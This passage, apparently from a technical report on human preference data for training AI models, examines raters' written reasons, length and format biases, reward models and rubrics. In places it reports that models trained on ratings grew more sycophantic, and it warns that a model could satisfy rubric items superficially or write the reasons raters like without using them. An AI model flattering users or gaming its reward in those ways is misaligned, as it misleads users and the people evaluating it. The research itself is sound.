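A rater can also paste the responses into a chatbot and ask it to explain why A is better. The explanation may describe A accurately, but it can't report what caused the rater's choice, because the chatbot has no information about the cause except what the rater typed. If the rater also asks the chatbot to choose, the label doesn't record a human preference either.

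Some raters may have a chatbot write their reasons. In *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, Veselovsky, Ribeiro and colleagues estimated that about 30% of crowd workers used a language model for a summarization task when nobody told them not to. Asking them not to and making it harder, for example by blocking copy and paste, cut the share by about half. The experiments date from 2023, and chatbots have since become better and far more common. Choosing between two responses takes less effort than summarizing a text, so workers may be more tempted to use a chatbot for the reason than for the choice. Wu also blocked copy and paste, but a rater can still retype a chatbot's answer.

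Some labeling tools supply an explanation themselves, such as an AI-written critique of each response. Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025), in *Arguments that Alter Minds*, tested how far such text can move people's judgments. They took 100 everyday questions, such as where someone without a car might listen to talk radio in private. For each, they used one correct and one incorrect answer from an existing test. GPT-4o wrote an argument for and an argument against each answer, and people rated how plausible the answer was on a five-point scale after reading one argument or both. The researchers compared these ratings with earlier ones that people had given without any argument:

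| Argument shown | Change for correct answers | Change for incorrect answers |
|---|---|---|
| For the answer | −0.26 and −0.44 | +0.47 and +0.45 |
| Against the answer | −1.39 and −1.08 | −0.49 and −0.45 |
| Both | −0.75 and −0.65 | +0.05 and −0.17 |

Each cell gives the results for two sets of 50 questions. Arguments against an answer had the clearest effect, lowering the ratings of correct answers by more than a point. Arguments in favor raised the ratings of incorrect answers but lowered those of correct ones. Palta and colleagues suggest that arguing for something obvious makes it sound less certain than it is.

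The ratings without arguments came from an earlier study, so differences between the two groups of people may explain part of each change. Those differences can't explain the gap between ratings made with arguments for an answer and ratings made with arguments against it, which was about one point for both correct and incorrect answers in the first set of questions. The arguments contained no new evidence about the situation, and the questions required only common sense, so people had little reason to defer to a machine.

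Palta and colleagues had people rate single answers, so the size of the effect on a choice between responses is unknown. If the effect also occurs there, an AI critique that points out A's lack of a template letter could stop the rater from choosing A as the best answer, even though the rater would not otherwise have minded the omission. The critique would also give the rater a reason to write down, so the label and the written reason would agree, but both would partly reflect the critique. To separate the rater's own judgment from the critique's influence, a developer can record the rater's choice and reason before showing any AI-written text, then let the rater revise them and save both versions.

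## How written reasons compare with what raters reward

The four pairs of stockings were identical, so differences between them could not explain why shoppers favored the pair on the right. AI responses differ in many ways at once, so researchers have to separate the influences statistically. They measure features of each response, use many judgments to estimate how much each feature raises or lowers a rating, and compare these estimates with what raters say matters to them.

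Suppose a rater scores four answers to each of 50 prompts. An answer twice as long as another answer to the same prompt gets eight more points on average, and no other measured feature explains the gap. Length then has a weight of eight points per doubling. If the rater said that short answers were best, that statement would conflict with the weight. However, the weight alone doesn't prove that length caused the higher scores.

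Comparing reasons with weights also depends on measuring what raters mean. Reasons often name perceived attributes, which are qualities a rater says a response has, such as being helpful or factual. The weights usually describe text features, which are properties measured from the response itself, such as its word count or number of headings. Two raters can agree on how many headings B has and still disagree about whether it is helpful.

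### Length and format in the ratings

Chen and colleagues made this comparison in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, their October 2026 study of PRISM. They measured 12 text features in each of 29,347 opening responses rated by 1,396 participants. Seven features stand in for attributes from PRISM's opening survey, which did not ask about the other five. For example, the density of numbers and capitalized words stands in for being factual and informative.

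The table shows the change in rating points associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in each feature. One standard deviation is a typical amount of variation among responses to the same prompt. The estimates adjust for the other features, which model wrote the response, and where the response appeared on the screen.

| Text feature | Rating points | Survey attribute it stands in for |
|---|---|---|
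| Length | +5.56 | None |
| Similarity in meaning to the prompt | +3.69 | Helpfulness |
| Refusals and "as an AI" disclaimers | −2.14 | None |
| Lists and headings | +1.93 | None |
| Coherence (no cut-off or repeated text) | +1.58 | Fluency |
| Cautions and caveats | +0.05 | Safety |

Length had the largest weight, though the survey never asked about it. It still mattered in later turns, where participants compared two responses from the same model, but its weight fell to 1.84 points. The model and screen position explained 19.5% of the variation in ratings within conversations, and adding all 12 features raised this to 25.6%, leaving most of the variation unexplained.

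Because of PRISM's 50-word limit, these weights describe differences among short answers only.

*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) brought back 530 of the participants two years later to compare four models, and found a similar preference for length. Each additional 100 characters in an opening answer multiplied its odds of being chosen by 1.57. If four answers were otherwise equally attractive, adding 100 characters to one would raise its chance of being chosen from 25% to 34%.

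Kirk and colleagues had trained two of the four models on PRISM's ratings. Those models' opening answers averaged 355 characters, compared with 306 for the same model without this training. AI graders also found the trained models more sycophantic and more likely to act like a friend. Participants gave higher ratings to responses with either trait, even after adjustment for length. Specific, tailored content was more strongly associated with ratings than either trait was. Training on ratings can therefore strengthen features that raters are unlikely to mention as reasons, such as flattery.

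### Priorities, importance ratings and written feedback

PRISM has three kinds of self-report to compare with these weights: the priorities participants stated in the opening survey, their later ratings of how much each attribute mattered in choosing a response, and their written feedback. Chen and colleagues call the importance ratings "reasons", but participants gave them with sliders rather than in writing.

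Chen and colleagues first tested whether people who gave an attribute higher priority also gave more weight to the text feature used as a proxy for it. On average they did not. The estimated link was 0.09 rating points, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

This result may reflect the features more than the people. The density of numbers and names doesn't show whether a claim is true. If D wrote its invented deadline as "7 days", the number would raise its factuality score. This density also had almost no relationship with how factual participants thought a response was, whereas length had a small one.

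The researchers therefore tried a measure based on people's perceptions. They used scores from half of the participants to profile how factual, safe or creative people had found each model's responses. They then checked whether people in the other half who prioritized an attribute gave higher ratings to models that the first half had scored highly on it. This time the average link was 0.93 points. When they paired each priority with the profile for a different attribute, it was −0.06, so the link was specific to the attribute.

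These profiles are rough because they describe a whole model instead of a particular response, and they include only responses that participants had picked as their favorites. Models that scored well on one attribute also tended to score well on the rest, with an average correlation of 0.92. After the researchers removed this shared quality, the link was only 0.29, though still clearly above zero. People's stated priorities seem to correspond modestly to something in their ratings.

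Participants' importance ratings also followed their perceptions of the responses more closely than measured features of the text. If a participant said a response was especially creative, they usually also said that creativity had been important in choosing it. The standardized association between these two scores was about 0.55, compared with 0.03 for the matching text feature and 0.045 for length. Part of the 0.55 is probably because participants gave both scores at the same time, in answer to similarly worded questions.

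Written feedback gave the clearest information about length. The researchers used rules that searched for phrases such as "too long" and found that 7% of participants asked for shorter answers and 24% asked for longer ones. People who asked for shorter answers in their other conversations gave length less weight when rating. This pattern also held when the researchers counted only requests from earlier conversations, so it doesn't depend on people commenting on ratings they had already given.

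People can give length less weight without preferring short answers. The estimates imply that someone who asked for shorter answers in half of their conversations would give length about 6 points less weight than someone who never asked, bringing that weight close to zero. The reduction is 3.5 points when only earlier conversations are counted, so longer answers would still have a small advantage. Both figures extrapolate well beyond what most participants did. The search rules also missed about four fifths of the requests that an independent reader would have found, and about a quarter of the cases they flagged were false alarms.

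The written feedback helped because some people mentioned length, while the survey's sliders covered only broader qualities. A slider for preferred answer length might have worked just as well, so the result doesn't show that writing reveals more than sliders do.

### Written reasons for particular choices

PRISM's written feedback covers whole conversations, so it can't show how well a reason explains one choice. The Community Alignment dataset has written reasons for individual choices. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) compared some of these reasons with features that an algorithm found.

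The method, first released in October 2025, finds features in the responses without researchers choosing them in advance. It converts each response into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then subtracts one response's numbers from the other's. A small neural network called a sparse autoencoder learns to reconstruct these differences from 32 recurring features, using about four for each pair. A language model then reads pairs in which a feature is strong and describes that feature, for example as "uses emojis". Finally, a regression estimates how much each feature changes a response's chance of winning, after adjusting for length.

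Headings, lists and bold text raised a response's win rate by 19 percentage points in Chatbot Arena. In Community Alignment, writing in paragraphs instead of bullet points lowered the win rate by 48 points, though an estimated 18% of raters preferred paragraphs.

The algorithm never used the raters' explanations, so the researchers could check its results against them. For 5,000 choices, a language model judged whether the written reason mentioned any of the roughly four features that distinguished the responses. It found a match for 60.4% of the reasons, compared with 33.3% when the researchers substituted four features that were not active in that pair.

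This is good evidence that raters often describe real differences between responses. It is weaker evidence that those differences caused their choices, because the test didn't require the matching feature to predict what raters chose. The 33.3% match rate for unrelated features suggests that many reasons are broad enough to fit several features.

*Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) instead asks a language model which principles would explain people's choices. Movva and colleagues compared this method with their own on five datasets. Of their top 50 features, 43 significantly predicted choices, compared with 28 of the 50 principles from *Inverse Constitutional AI*. The principles tended to be general, such as answering "with creativity and clarity", and missed Chatbot Arena voters' preferences for formatting and for unsafe answers over refusals. When asked for reasons, a language model may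 simply suggest a cause that sounds sensible, as the people in Nisbett and Wilson's experiments did.

People also find such reasons convincing. In *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings*, Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou (2025) had GPT-4o suggest why Chatbot Arena voters had preferred the winning response in each of about 18,000 pairs. They grouped the suggestions into 21 categories, led by clarity, thoroughness and accuracy. Then they showed 50 other people 20 pairs each, told them which response had won and asked why. Participants could select several options from a list containing GPT-4o's reason for that pair, four reasons from elsewhere in the data, and "other".

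Participants selected GPT-4o's reason in more than 70% of cases and "other" in 8.35%. Vodrahalli and colleagues conclude that their categories cover over 90% of real human preferences. That conclusion is too strong because these participants had not made the original choices and could judge only which reason seemed plausible, much like the observers who guessed what would affect opinions of a job applicant. People also rarely select "other" when a list already contains a reasonable option.

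A developer can also ask raters to review their own explanations. In VariErr NLI, a 2024 dataset by Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, four annotators labeled 500 pairs of sentences according to whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. They explained each label and later judged whether each of the 1,933 explanations supported its label. Annotators rejected some of their own explanations, and the researchers treated a label as an error if the annotator who chose it no longer accepted any explanation for it.

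This kind of review can find careless labels, but it can't show whether an explanation was honest or complete. A rater might reject "I liked the headings" as a poor reason for choosing B even though the headings did cause the choice. Another might accept "B is thorough" because it sounds respectable. Preference labels are also harder to review than labels for sentence pairs, because the meaning of a sentence pair limits which labels are defensible.

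### Predicting a person's next choice

If reasons and priorities describe what a person rewards, they should help predict that person's future choices. Chen and colleagues tested this on conversations they had set aside. A model that treated everyone alike put 65.8% of response pairs in the right order. The researchers then added personal information, including stated priorities, importance ratings, written feedback, demographics and each person's past ratings.

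Adding personal information raised accuracy by at most 0.13 percentage points. Written feedback and a person's past taste for particular models each produced that gain, but only the result for written feedback was distinguishable from zero. Stated priorities produced no detectable improvement, and demographics lowered accuracy by 0.55 points. Replacing the shared model with a more flexible one, still without personal information, raised accuracy by 1.11 points.

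People may still differ in lasting ways. After adjusting for how widely each person spread their ratings, the researchers estimated an average weight on length of 0.23, with a standard deviation of 0.17 between people. If those differences follow a bell curve, about 9% of people would prefer shorter answers when everything else is equal. But participants had only about six conversations each, too few to identify who those people were. Weights estimated from one half of a person's conversations correlated at only 0.02 with weights from the other half. In simulations where people really did differ, the correlation was almost as low.

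Kirk and colleagues also found little benefit from individual data. Participants chose the opening answer from the model tuned to their own past ratings as the best 31.8% of the time, compared with 28.5% for the model trained on everyone's ratings. That gap was at the edge of statistical significance, and after full conversations the two models did not differ significantly in how often they ranked first. A model that instead received a written description of the participant did worse than a generic one, largely because its answers were shorter.

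Changing tastes don't seem to explain why stated preferences help so little. When Kirk and colleagues showed participants the descriptions of an ideal AI that the participants had written two years earlier, 92% agreed that their description still reflected their preferences. That figure may overstate their consistency, since people in choice blindness experiments often accept statements they never made. However, participants could edit their descriptions, and fewer than half did.

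*LiteraryTaste* (Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2025), a study of fiction, seems to show a wider gap between what people say and what they choose, though its evidence is weaker than it looks. The study surveyed 60 readers about their habits and tastes, then had each reader choose one from each of 100 pairs of short literary passages. A model trained on 90 of a reader's choices predicted the other ten with 75.8% accuracy. The best model that used the survey answers reached about 63%.

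The higher figure is inflated because the researchers tested the model on the ten test choices after each of ten rounds of training and kept its best score. If the rounds were independent guesses, the best of ten would average about 74% by luck. They aren't independent, so the inflation is smaller, but it could still account for much of the gap. A simpler model trained on readers' own choices, whose score wasn't picked this way, reached about 62%, roughly the same as the best survey-based model. Chung and colleagues also acknowledge that they may have asked the wrong survey questions and that 60 readers may be too few to learn how answers relate to choices.

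### Why reports and weights differ

For stated priorities in PRISM, the best-supported explanation is that the text features didn't capture what participants meant. The link between those priorities and what participants rewarded was close to zero when Chen and colleagues used their text features, and clearly positive when they used other people's perceptions. If participants had been wrong about their priorities, a better measure of the same attributes should not have helped. But the perception-based profiles also average over many raters, so some of their advantage may come from being less noisy.

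Preferences also vary with the prompt. In PRISM, raters gave length more weight when the prompt was long or the topic was controversial, and they penalized refusals less on controversial topics. For most features, the weight varied at least as much between one person's conversations as between people. Vodrahalli and colleagues found that humor and engagement mattered for prompts about the arts but hardly at all for prompts about computer science.

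A weight can look like a value judgment when it only reflects the prompts in the dataset. In Community Alignment, mentioning environmental sustainability lowered a response's win rate by 34 points, although 75% of the raters placed themselves at the political center or on the left. Movva and colleagues read the examples and found that sustainability was usually irrelevant to the prompt. For example, someone asked for outfit ideas for a formal event, and one response recommended renting clothes to reduce waste. A rater could reject that response and still truthfully say that sustainability matters to them. But differences in prompts don't explain all the differences between people. In PRISM, the estimated differences in how much people valued length barely changed after adjusting for conversation type and prompt length.

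Poor self-knowledge is harder to test. Morris and colleagues found that people could report fairly accurately how much weight they gave each attribute, but that study had 100 choices from each person and a fixed list of attributes. With about six conversations per person, the estimated weights are so imprecise that they would match the reported weights only weakly, even if people knew their own weights perfectly.

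The preference for length also leaves open whether raters' written reasons are accurate. Participants tended to see longer responses as more factual and informative. Someone who says "I chose it because it was informative" may be reporting that impression correctly without knowing that length helped create it. If the longer response did contain more information, the reason also describes the response correctly. Chen and colleagues suggest an experiment in which researchers vary qualities such as accuracy separately from concrete features such as length, and ask people beforehand how much each matters. Someone who said that only accuracy mattered but kept choosing padded answers over equally accurate short ones would be wrong about their own choices.

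## Putting written reasons to use

A developer can benefit from written reasons without knowing whether they caused the choices. Having to write "D sounds made up" might make the rater read D more carefully. The developer could also use the remark to train a reward model to detect invented laws, to write a rule for scoring other answers, or to help the rater correct what a model has inferred about them. Each use requires something different to be true of the reason.

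### Asking for reasons to get better labels

A rater who is paid per judgment can click a button without reading anything. Inventing a believable reason takes about as much work as doing the task honestly, so requiring one makes cheating less worthwhile. Having to give a reason may also make an honest rater look at the responses again.

McDonnell, Lease and colleagues (2016), in *Why Is That Relevant?*, tested this on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Workers judged whether each of 700 web pages was relevant to a search, such as one for dogs to adopt. In one version they gave only a judgment, and in the other they also copied two or three supporting sentences from the page. Both versions paid five cents, and five workers judged each page in each version. The researchers checked the results against existing labels from TREC, a long-running program for evaluating search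 engines.

| Measure | Judgment only | Judgment and excerpt |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of one worker | 65% | 80% |
| Accuracy of five workers combined | 86% | 92% |
| Agreement, corrected for chance | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| Average time per page, experienced workers | 27 seconds | 29 seconds |

These gains came only from asking for excerpts, since the researchers ignored what the excerpts contained. The small increase in time applies only to workers who judged at least 20 pages. They made up 8% of the workforce but did about half the work, and even they were slower with excerpts at first. If each rater labels only a few items, writing reasons will add more time than the table shows.

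Dropping judgments whose excerpts overlapped little with other workers' excerpts raised the accuracy of five workers' combined judgments from 92% to 96%. In a third version, a second worker saw the first worker's judgment and excerpt and could change the judgment. These reviewers corrected 82% of the mistakes and introduced no new ones.

Workers on Mechanical Turk choose their own tasks, so the excerpt may have driven careless people away instead of making the same people more careful. The labels improve either way, but a company with a fixed team of raters would benefit only if the excerpt made its raters more careful.

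Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues (2018) later scaled the design up to about 25,000 judgments in *Crowd vs. Expert*, a study of why crowd workers disagree with experts. Software can check that a copied excerpt appears on the page, but no similar check is possible for a reason in the rater's own words, such as "A tells me what to do first."

The results for free text are less encouraging. *Annotator Rationales for Labeling Tasks in Crowdsourcing* (Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues, 2020) reviews several earlier experiments. In one from 2017, asking for written justifications did not by itself make image labels more accurate. In another from 2016, workers justified their answers and then reconsidered them after reading an argument for the opposite answer. Accuracy usually rose, but spending the same money on more labels raised it more.

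Later projects have mostly required reasons without testing whether they help. For a dataset on privacy, *PrivacyAlign* (Tamber, Puri and colleagues, 2026) set a minimum length for explanations and used a language model to flag vague ones. The team then reviewed raters with many flags and removed all the labels of those whose work was poor. This is a sensible way to find careless raters, although an explanation written by a chatbot would probably pass. Every rater had to give reasons, so the project can't show whether the requirement improved the labels.

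Preferences are also harder to check, because they lack the expert labels that McDonnell and colleagues had. A rater who wants a template letter will mention different parts of the deposit answers from a rater who wants a short reply, so filtering by overlap could remove a label just because the rater has unusual taste.

### Training on the reasons themselves

A written reason might tell a reward model directly which difference between two responses mattered to the rater.

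*HelpSteer2-Preference*, which Nvidia released in October 2024, was an early test of using written reasons. Raters compared two responses and explained their choice in a text box, writing four sentences on average. The researchers split each explanation into a statement of which response was better and an elaboration. They discarded the 7.6% that contained no such statement. Some of these called the responses equally good, which the rating scale did not allow.

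The team then trained the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model to read two responses, write a comparison like the raters' and name the better one. They trained another copy only to name the better one. The table gives the scores of both models and the team's best Bradley-Terry model on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 comparisons with known answers. "Chat-Hard" covers pairs of good chat responses that are hard to rank, and "Reasoning" covers math and code.

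| Model trained on | Overall | Chat-Hard | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons and choices | 88.1 | 82.2 | 84.9 |
| Choices only | 90.0 | 80.0 | 90.9 |
| Best Bradley-Terry model | 94.1 | 85.7 | 98.1 |

The first two rows are the fair comparison for the effect of including reasons. The Bradley-Terry model also learned from separate helpfulness ratings and scores each response on its own, so its lead doesn't measure that effect. Including reasons lowered the overall score by about two points, mostly because of lower scores in math and code, but raised the score by about two points on Chat-Hard, the category closest to the training data. The researchers suspect that the model is better at working out for itself why one response is better than at learning this from people's explanations. They also warn that more data or more structured reasons could change the result.

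Machine-written reasons can also be useful in training. *Data-Centric Human Preference Optimization with Rationales* (2024) added them to existing preference data and found that models learned from fewer examples and favored long answers less. Such reasons can only point out differences between the responses, but that was apparently enough to produce these improvements.

#### Breaking reasons into points

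Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had more success with human reasons in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* by giving them the structure that *HelpSteer2-Preference* lacked. They took the reasons from HelpSteer3, a later dataset in the same series, and used GPT-5 to split each one into separate, concrete points and remove vague remarks.

In one example, a user wanted ads of at most 100 characters for a game called Tips. The rater preferred the second set of ads because the first exceeded the limit and never named the game. The rater also objected to the first set's hashtags and noted that the second set left out the idea of playing in advance. OpenAI's o3-mini model also chose the second set, but for its emoji and a heading that described the ads as under 100 characters. It matched none of the rater's four points. The larger o3 model counted the characters and matched three of them.

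To train a reward model on these points, the researchers multiplied two scores. The first is 1 if the model picks the rater's preferred response and 0 otherwise. The second measures how well the model's list of reasons matches the rater's, with more credit for matches near the top. A correct choice with no matching reasons therefore scores 0. These models beat models trained only on choices by 3% and 7% on two benchmarks. They also recovered 37% of the raters' points, compared with 25% for the choice-only models.

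The best of 19 existing models recovered only about 40% of the points. Two people who prefer the same ad may give different reasons, so 100% is not a realistic target. A model could also learn to write the reasons raters like without using them to decide. The benchmark gains don't depend on the model's stated reasons, so they are better evidence that the method works than the rise in matching reasons.

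A small experiment from October 2026 gives grounds for caution about where such gains come from. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) added human reasons to reward models for agents, and three annotators compared the agents' behavior without knowing which method had produced it. Adding reasons raised the rate at which they preferred the agent from 33% to 65% in one setting and from 23% to 67% in another. A general regularization term, which constrains training without using reasons, reached 68% and 82%, and using both gave 67% and 80%. Reasons helped when the model was poorly constrained, but regularization alone was cheaper and worked at least as well.

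#### Showing reasons to an AI judge

Tamber and colleagues kept the reasons as text and showed them to an AI judge during training. Their dataset covers assistants that send messages for a user. Such an assistant might reveal a colleague's illness when explaining a missed meeting, or leave out the new meeting time. For each of 1,350 pairs of messages, raters marked whether either message leaked sensitive information or omitted something necessary, chose the better one and explained their judgment. They then saw an AI-written comparison of what each message contained and could revise their answers. This order protects the first judgment from the influence that Palta and colleagues found AI-written arguments can have.

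The team compared two ways of turning these annotations into a reward:

- An AI judge compared new messages after reading what raters had said about two earlier messages for the same prompt, including their written reasons. The judge itself received no training.
- A trained reward model learned from the raters' preferences and leak labels across all the prompts. It never saw the written reasons, and it did not see the annotations for a prompt when scoring new messages.

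The table shows how often three small models wrote a "clean" message, one that neither leaked nor omitted anything important.

| Model | Before training | With the trained reward model | With the judge that read annotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 18.9% | 25.8% | 27.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 13.3% | 18.4% | 28.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-4B | 19.1% | 26.1% | 32.6% |

The judge that read annotations did better every time, but the written reasons may not explain its advantage. It was also given the labels for the exact prompt it was judging, including the omission labels, which the researchers had left out of the reward model's training because they were too sparse. Models trained with that reward model learned to protect privacy partly by saying less, and about 60% of their messages omitted something necessary. A clearer test would give the judge the same labels with and without the written reasons.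 The AI judges that graded the final messages also read human annotations, so the evaluation resembled the method that did better.

The median training prompt had only two raters, although the researchers collected more annotations when raters disagreed without a clear majority. One person's explanation could therefore make up half the human guidance for a prompt. The researchers told the judge that raters can disagree or miss things, and that it should use their annotations as guidance rather than assume they are correct.

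### Sorting reasons into categories

A developer with thousands of written reasons also needs a way to summarize them. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) collected 29,736 comments from 7,434 Americans on AI answers to contested political questions. Each participant rated an answer on seven statements, such as "This AI response is fair", and wrote at least 60 characters about what they liked or disliked.

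The researchers started with the comments that came with high ratings. GPT-5 and human coders identified 25 common reasons for liking an answer, and GPT-5-mini then labeled the comments by reason so that the researchers could count each one. They repeated the process for low ratings and found 22 reasons for disliking an answer.

The categories showed complaints that the ratings alone would have hidden. Answers that gave a paragraph to each side received low ratings in only 4% of cases, compared with 14% for one-sided answers. But people who disliked them complained more often about unclear writing, and about treating a one-sided question as if it had two sides, than critics of the models' ordinary answers did. One participant wrote of school vouchers, "There are not two sides of this coin."

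The list of categories drew only on cases with high ratings (37%) or low ratings (8%), so it may be missing mild complaints from the majority in between. The counts measure how often people mention a reason, which can differ greatly from how much it affects their choices, as PRISM showed for length.

### Turning reasons into rubrics

Unlike categories, which describe existing comments, rubrics can score new responses. Hitzig and colleagues built such rubrics for CoVal from OpenAI's consultation, in which participants ranked four responses to each prompt.

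After the ranking, participants saw six prepared criteria for a response to that prompt and rated each from −10 to 10. A positive rating meant the response should meet the criterion, a negative rating meant it should not, and the size of the rating showed how much the participant cared. Participants could also write and rate their own criteria. Nobody else saw these, so each has only its author's rating.

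Language models then removed written criteria that were unusable, such as "I like this", or self-contradictory, such as "be neutral and take a position on one side." About 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts remained. The researchers turned them into two versions:

- **CoVal-full** keeps all the remaining criteria, including conflicting ones. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion rules out religious commentary unless the user asks for it, and another requires Islamic context.
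- **CoVal-core** keeps at most four criteria per prompt. Language models, with human review, reworded things to avoid as instructions, merged duplicates, and selected the highest-rated criteria that were compatible with each other.

In CoVal-core, a response's score is the share of criteria it meets. In CoVal-full, each criterion's weight is its average rating multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. If 16 people give a prepared criterion an average rating of 6, its weight is 6 × 2 = 12. If one person writes a criterion and rates it 10, its weight is 10, so one person's strong preference can count for nearly as much as the moderate preference of 16 people.

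#### Why the two validation figures differ

For the validation with 982 raters and 140 prompts, a model rewrote the top-ranked response to each prompt twice. One rewrite incorporated up to three criteria from the rubric, and the other was meant only to be clearer and more helpful. The raters, 297 of whom were new to the project, ranked the original and the two rewrites. The rubrics matched a little over 60% of individual choices, but they matched more of the pairs in the raters' average ranking (75% for CoVal-full and 76% for CoVal-core).

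These figures differ because averaging hides disagreement between raters. Suppose that in every pair, 70% of raters prefer the same response. Even a rubric that always matched the majority would be wrong about 30% of individual choices. A rubric that matched the majority on 75% of pairs would agree with individuals 60% of the time (0.75 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.3), which is close to the real result. The 75% figure is more useful to developers who want to know the group's average preference, while the 60% figure is more useful to those who want to predict a particular person's choice.

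The rubrics did worse on the original four responses, where CoVal-full matched the average order on 61% of pairs and CoVal-core on 58%. Hitzig and colleagues caution that the two studies are hard to compare. Still, larger gaps in rubric scores predicted choices better, so the original responses should have been easier to order because their scores had a wider range. Part of the difference may be due to the number of raters. Each prompt had about 17 participants in the original study but could have up to 140 in the follow-up, so the original average order was less reliable. The original responses also took different points of view, while the new ones were versions of a single popular response. The rubrics may be better at choosing between versions of an answer people already like than at choosing between viewpoints.

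#### Whose criteria survive

Selecting the highest-rated compatible criteria favors the dominant views among participants, as Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge. In one prompt, a parent asked for help talking to a child about "our beliefs on being gay." Under CoVal-core, the response should affirm that same-sex relationships are as morally legitimate as heterosexual ones. Some parents who send that message would want the opposite, but a merged rubric can't include both criteria.

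The validation could not detect this loss. It compared the rubrics with either a typical rater or the average of all raters, and dropping a minority's criteria lowers the score only slightly on either measure. CoVal-core did as well as CoVal-full, and the two ranked about 90% of pairs the same way.

Unlike a preference label, a rubric lists criteria that readers can see and dispute. GPT-5's "thinking" version scored higher than its chat version on the parent's prompt because its answer encouraged expressing unconditional love and included a short script. A developer who considers the first criterion inappropriate can remove it and recalculate the scores. Using the rubrics as a training target is riskier, because a model could learn to write long answers that satisfy each item superficially.

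### Letting raters correct what a model inferred

A developer can show raters what a model concluded from their choice and ask whether it is right, instead of starting them with a blank text box. For example, after a rater picks A, the model might conclude that they like short answers and don't care about template letters. On seeing this, the rater could reply that they would have liked a letter, but not six headings.

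Wojtowicz and colleagues tested this with 450 people choosing between actions in moral dilemmas and 449 choosing between films. They registered their hypotheses and tests in advance. Each person made 20 choices. The preference model used ten of the method's named dimensions for each topic, such as emotional depth or humor for films.

One group in each experiment only made choices. The other two also saw three inferences after each choice, on the dimensions where the options differed most. One of these groups could keep or delete each inference, and the other could move it along a five-step scale, which for films ran from "prefer to skip" to "love". The researchers combined the edits with the choices and tested how well the model predicted each choice from that person's other choices.

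| Change to the model | Moral dilemmas | Films |
|---|---|---|
| Named dimensions instead of random ones, no edits | +8.1 points | +6.8 points |
| Adding edits: keep or delete | +4.5 points | −0.7 points |
| Adding edits: five-step scale | +2.3 points | +2.6 points |

The last two rows show gains on top of the named dimensions. All the changes were statistically significant except the small loss for films. The largest gain came from limiting the model to sensible dimensions, which required no explanation from the participants. Edits added less, and the better way of editing differed between the two topics. Edits helped most when the model had only a few choices to learn from, and the model without edits largely caught up by the end of the session. Editing is therefore most useful when each rater labels only a few items.

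The gains in the table also depend on how much weight the model gives the edits. The setting used during the sessions gave them too much, so the researchers chose a better one afterward and tested it on participants whose data had not influenced the choice. A developer working on a new subject would need a pilot study to find the right setting.

The film results also show why a rater's approval is weak evidence that an inference is correct. People who could keep or delete inferences clearly preferred the profile that included their edits, even though it predicted their choices no better. The rater sees a plausible statement and only has to accept it, much as people in choice blindness experiments accept as their own a choice they didn't make.

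Neither experiment used AI responses, which are harder to describe with a short list of dimensions. A correction screen for the deposit task might list "short answers" and "useful questions" but have no entry for D's invented law.

### What each use needs from a reason

Raters' written reasons sometimes misstate why they made a choice. For example, a rater might choose response A because it is short but write that it asks where the tenant lives. The comment describes A accurately but doesn't explain the choice. How much this matters depends on how the developer uses the comment.

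| Use | What has to be true | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Quality control | Having to give a reason makes raters more careful, or deters careless ones | Ask a random half of the raters for reasons and compare the labels |
| Training data | The reason points to a difference that also matters in other responses | Train on the same labels with and without the reasons |
| Rubric | People prefer new responses that meet the criterion | Have people compare responses that differ on it |
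| Correction | Raters can recognize their own preferences when they see them described | Predict the same rater's later choices with and without the edits |

The rater's mistake about their own reason does no harm to quality control as long as writing the sentence made them read the answers. In training, the remark could teach a reward model to favor useful questions. That would be an improvement if other raters also value them, even though the remark misstates why this rater made the choice.

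In a rubric, the remark would become the criterion that the answer should ask where the tenant lives. The developer can test this criterion by showing people two versions of A, one with the question and one without. If they prefer the version with the question, the criterion is useful even though it did not cause the original choice. If they don't, the developer can drop it, even if the rater was sincere.

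Correction is the use most vulnerable to the mistake. The model might correctly infer that the rater likes short answers, and the rater might delete that inference, believing that their choices depended on the question instead. The rater's next few choices would show whether the inference was right, but only if the developer keeps some of them out of training.

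## What a small panel can establish

Three of the five raters in the worked example picked A as the best deposit answer. Another five raters could easily have favored B, so this result doesn't establish that most people would pick A. Labels on 1,000 more prompts wouldn't establish that either, although they would help to show whether people usually prefer the model that wrote A.

A panel can be too small in three ways, and more items help with only one of them:

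| Shortage | What can go wrong | Whether more items help |
|---|---|---|
| Few raters per item | The panel's majority on an item differs from the population's | Yes for an average over many items, no for the verdict on one |
| Few raters in the whole study | One person's taste affects every result | Hardly |
| Raters who resemble one another | Everyone has the same taste or makes the same mistake | No |

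InstructGPT's labels came from only about 40 contractors, and OpenAI usually collected one label per comparison to save money. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF, a few dozen of the most active crowd workers supplied most of the data. *HelpSteer3-Preference* drew on over 6,400 people from 77 countries and regions, but has only three to five labels per pair.

Even 6,400 raters can judge alike if a few companies train them. HelpSteer3 used one company's raters for general, science and programming prompts, and another's for prompts in languages other than English. The first group mostly called one response clearly better, while the second gave more near-ties. The researchers suspect that the first company's training encouraged strong judgments, though the multilingual prompts may also have been easier.

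### How often a small majority is right

Suppose each rater independently sides with the population's majority 65% of the time. A panel's majority will then match the population's this often:

| Raters | Panel matches the population |
|---|---|
| 1 | 65% |
| 3 | 72% |
| 5 | 76% |
| 7 | 80% |
| 29 | 95% |

Seven raters still give the wrong verdict on one item in five.

A developer has to estimate the population's split from the panel's votes. If five of seven raters prefer A to B, the 95% interval for the share of the population that prefers A runs from about 36% to 92%. A 7–0 vote gives an interval of 65% to 100%, and a 3–0 vote gives 44% to 100%, so three unanimous raters don't establish that a majority of the population prefers A. If the population were evenly divided, a panel of seven would still split 5–2 or more lopsidedly 45% of the time.

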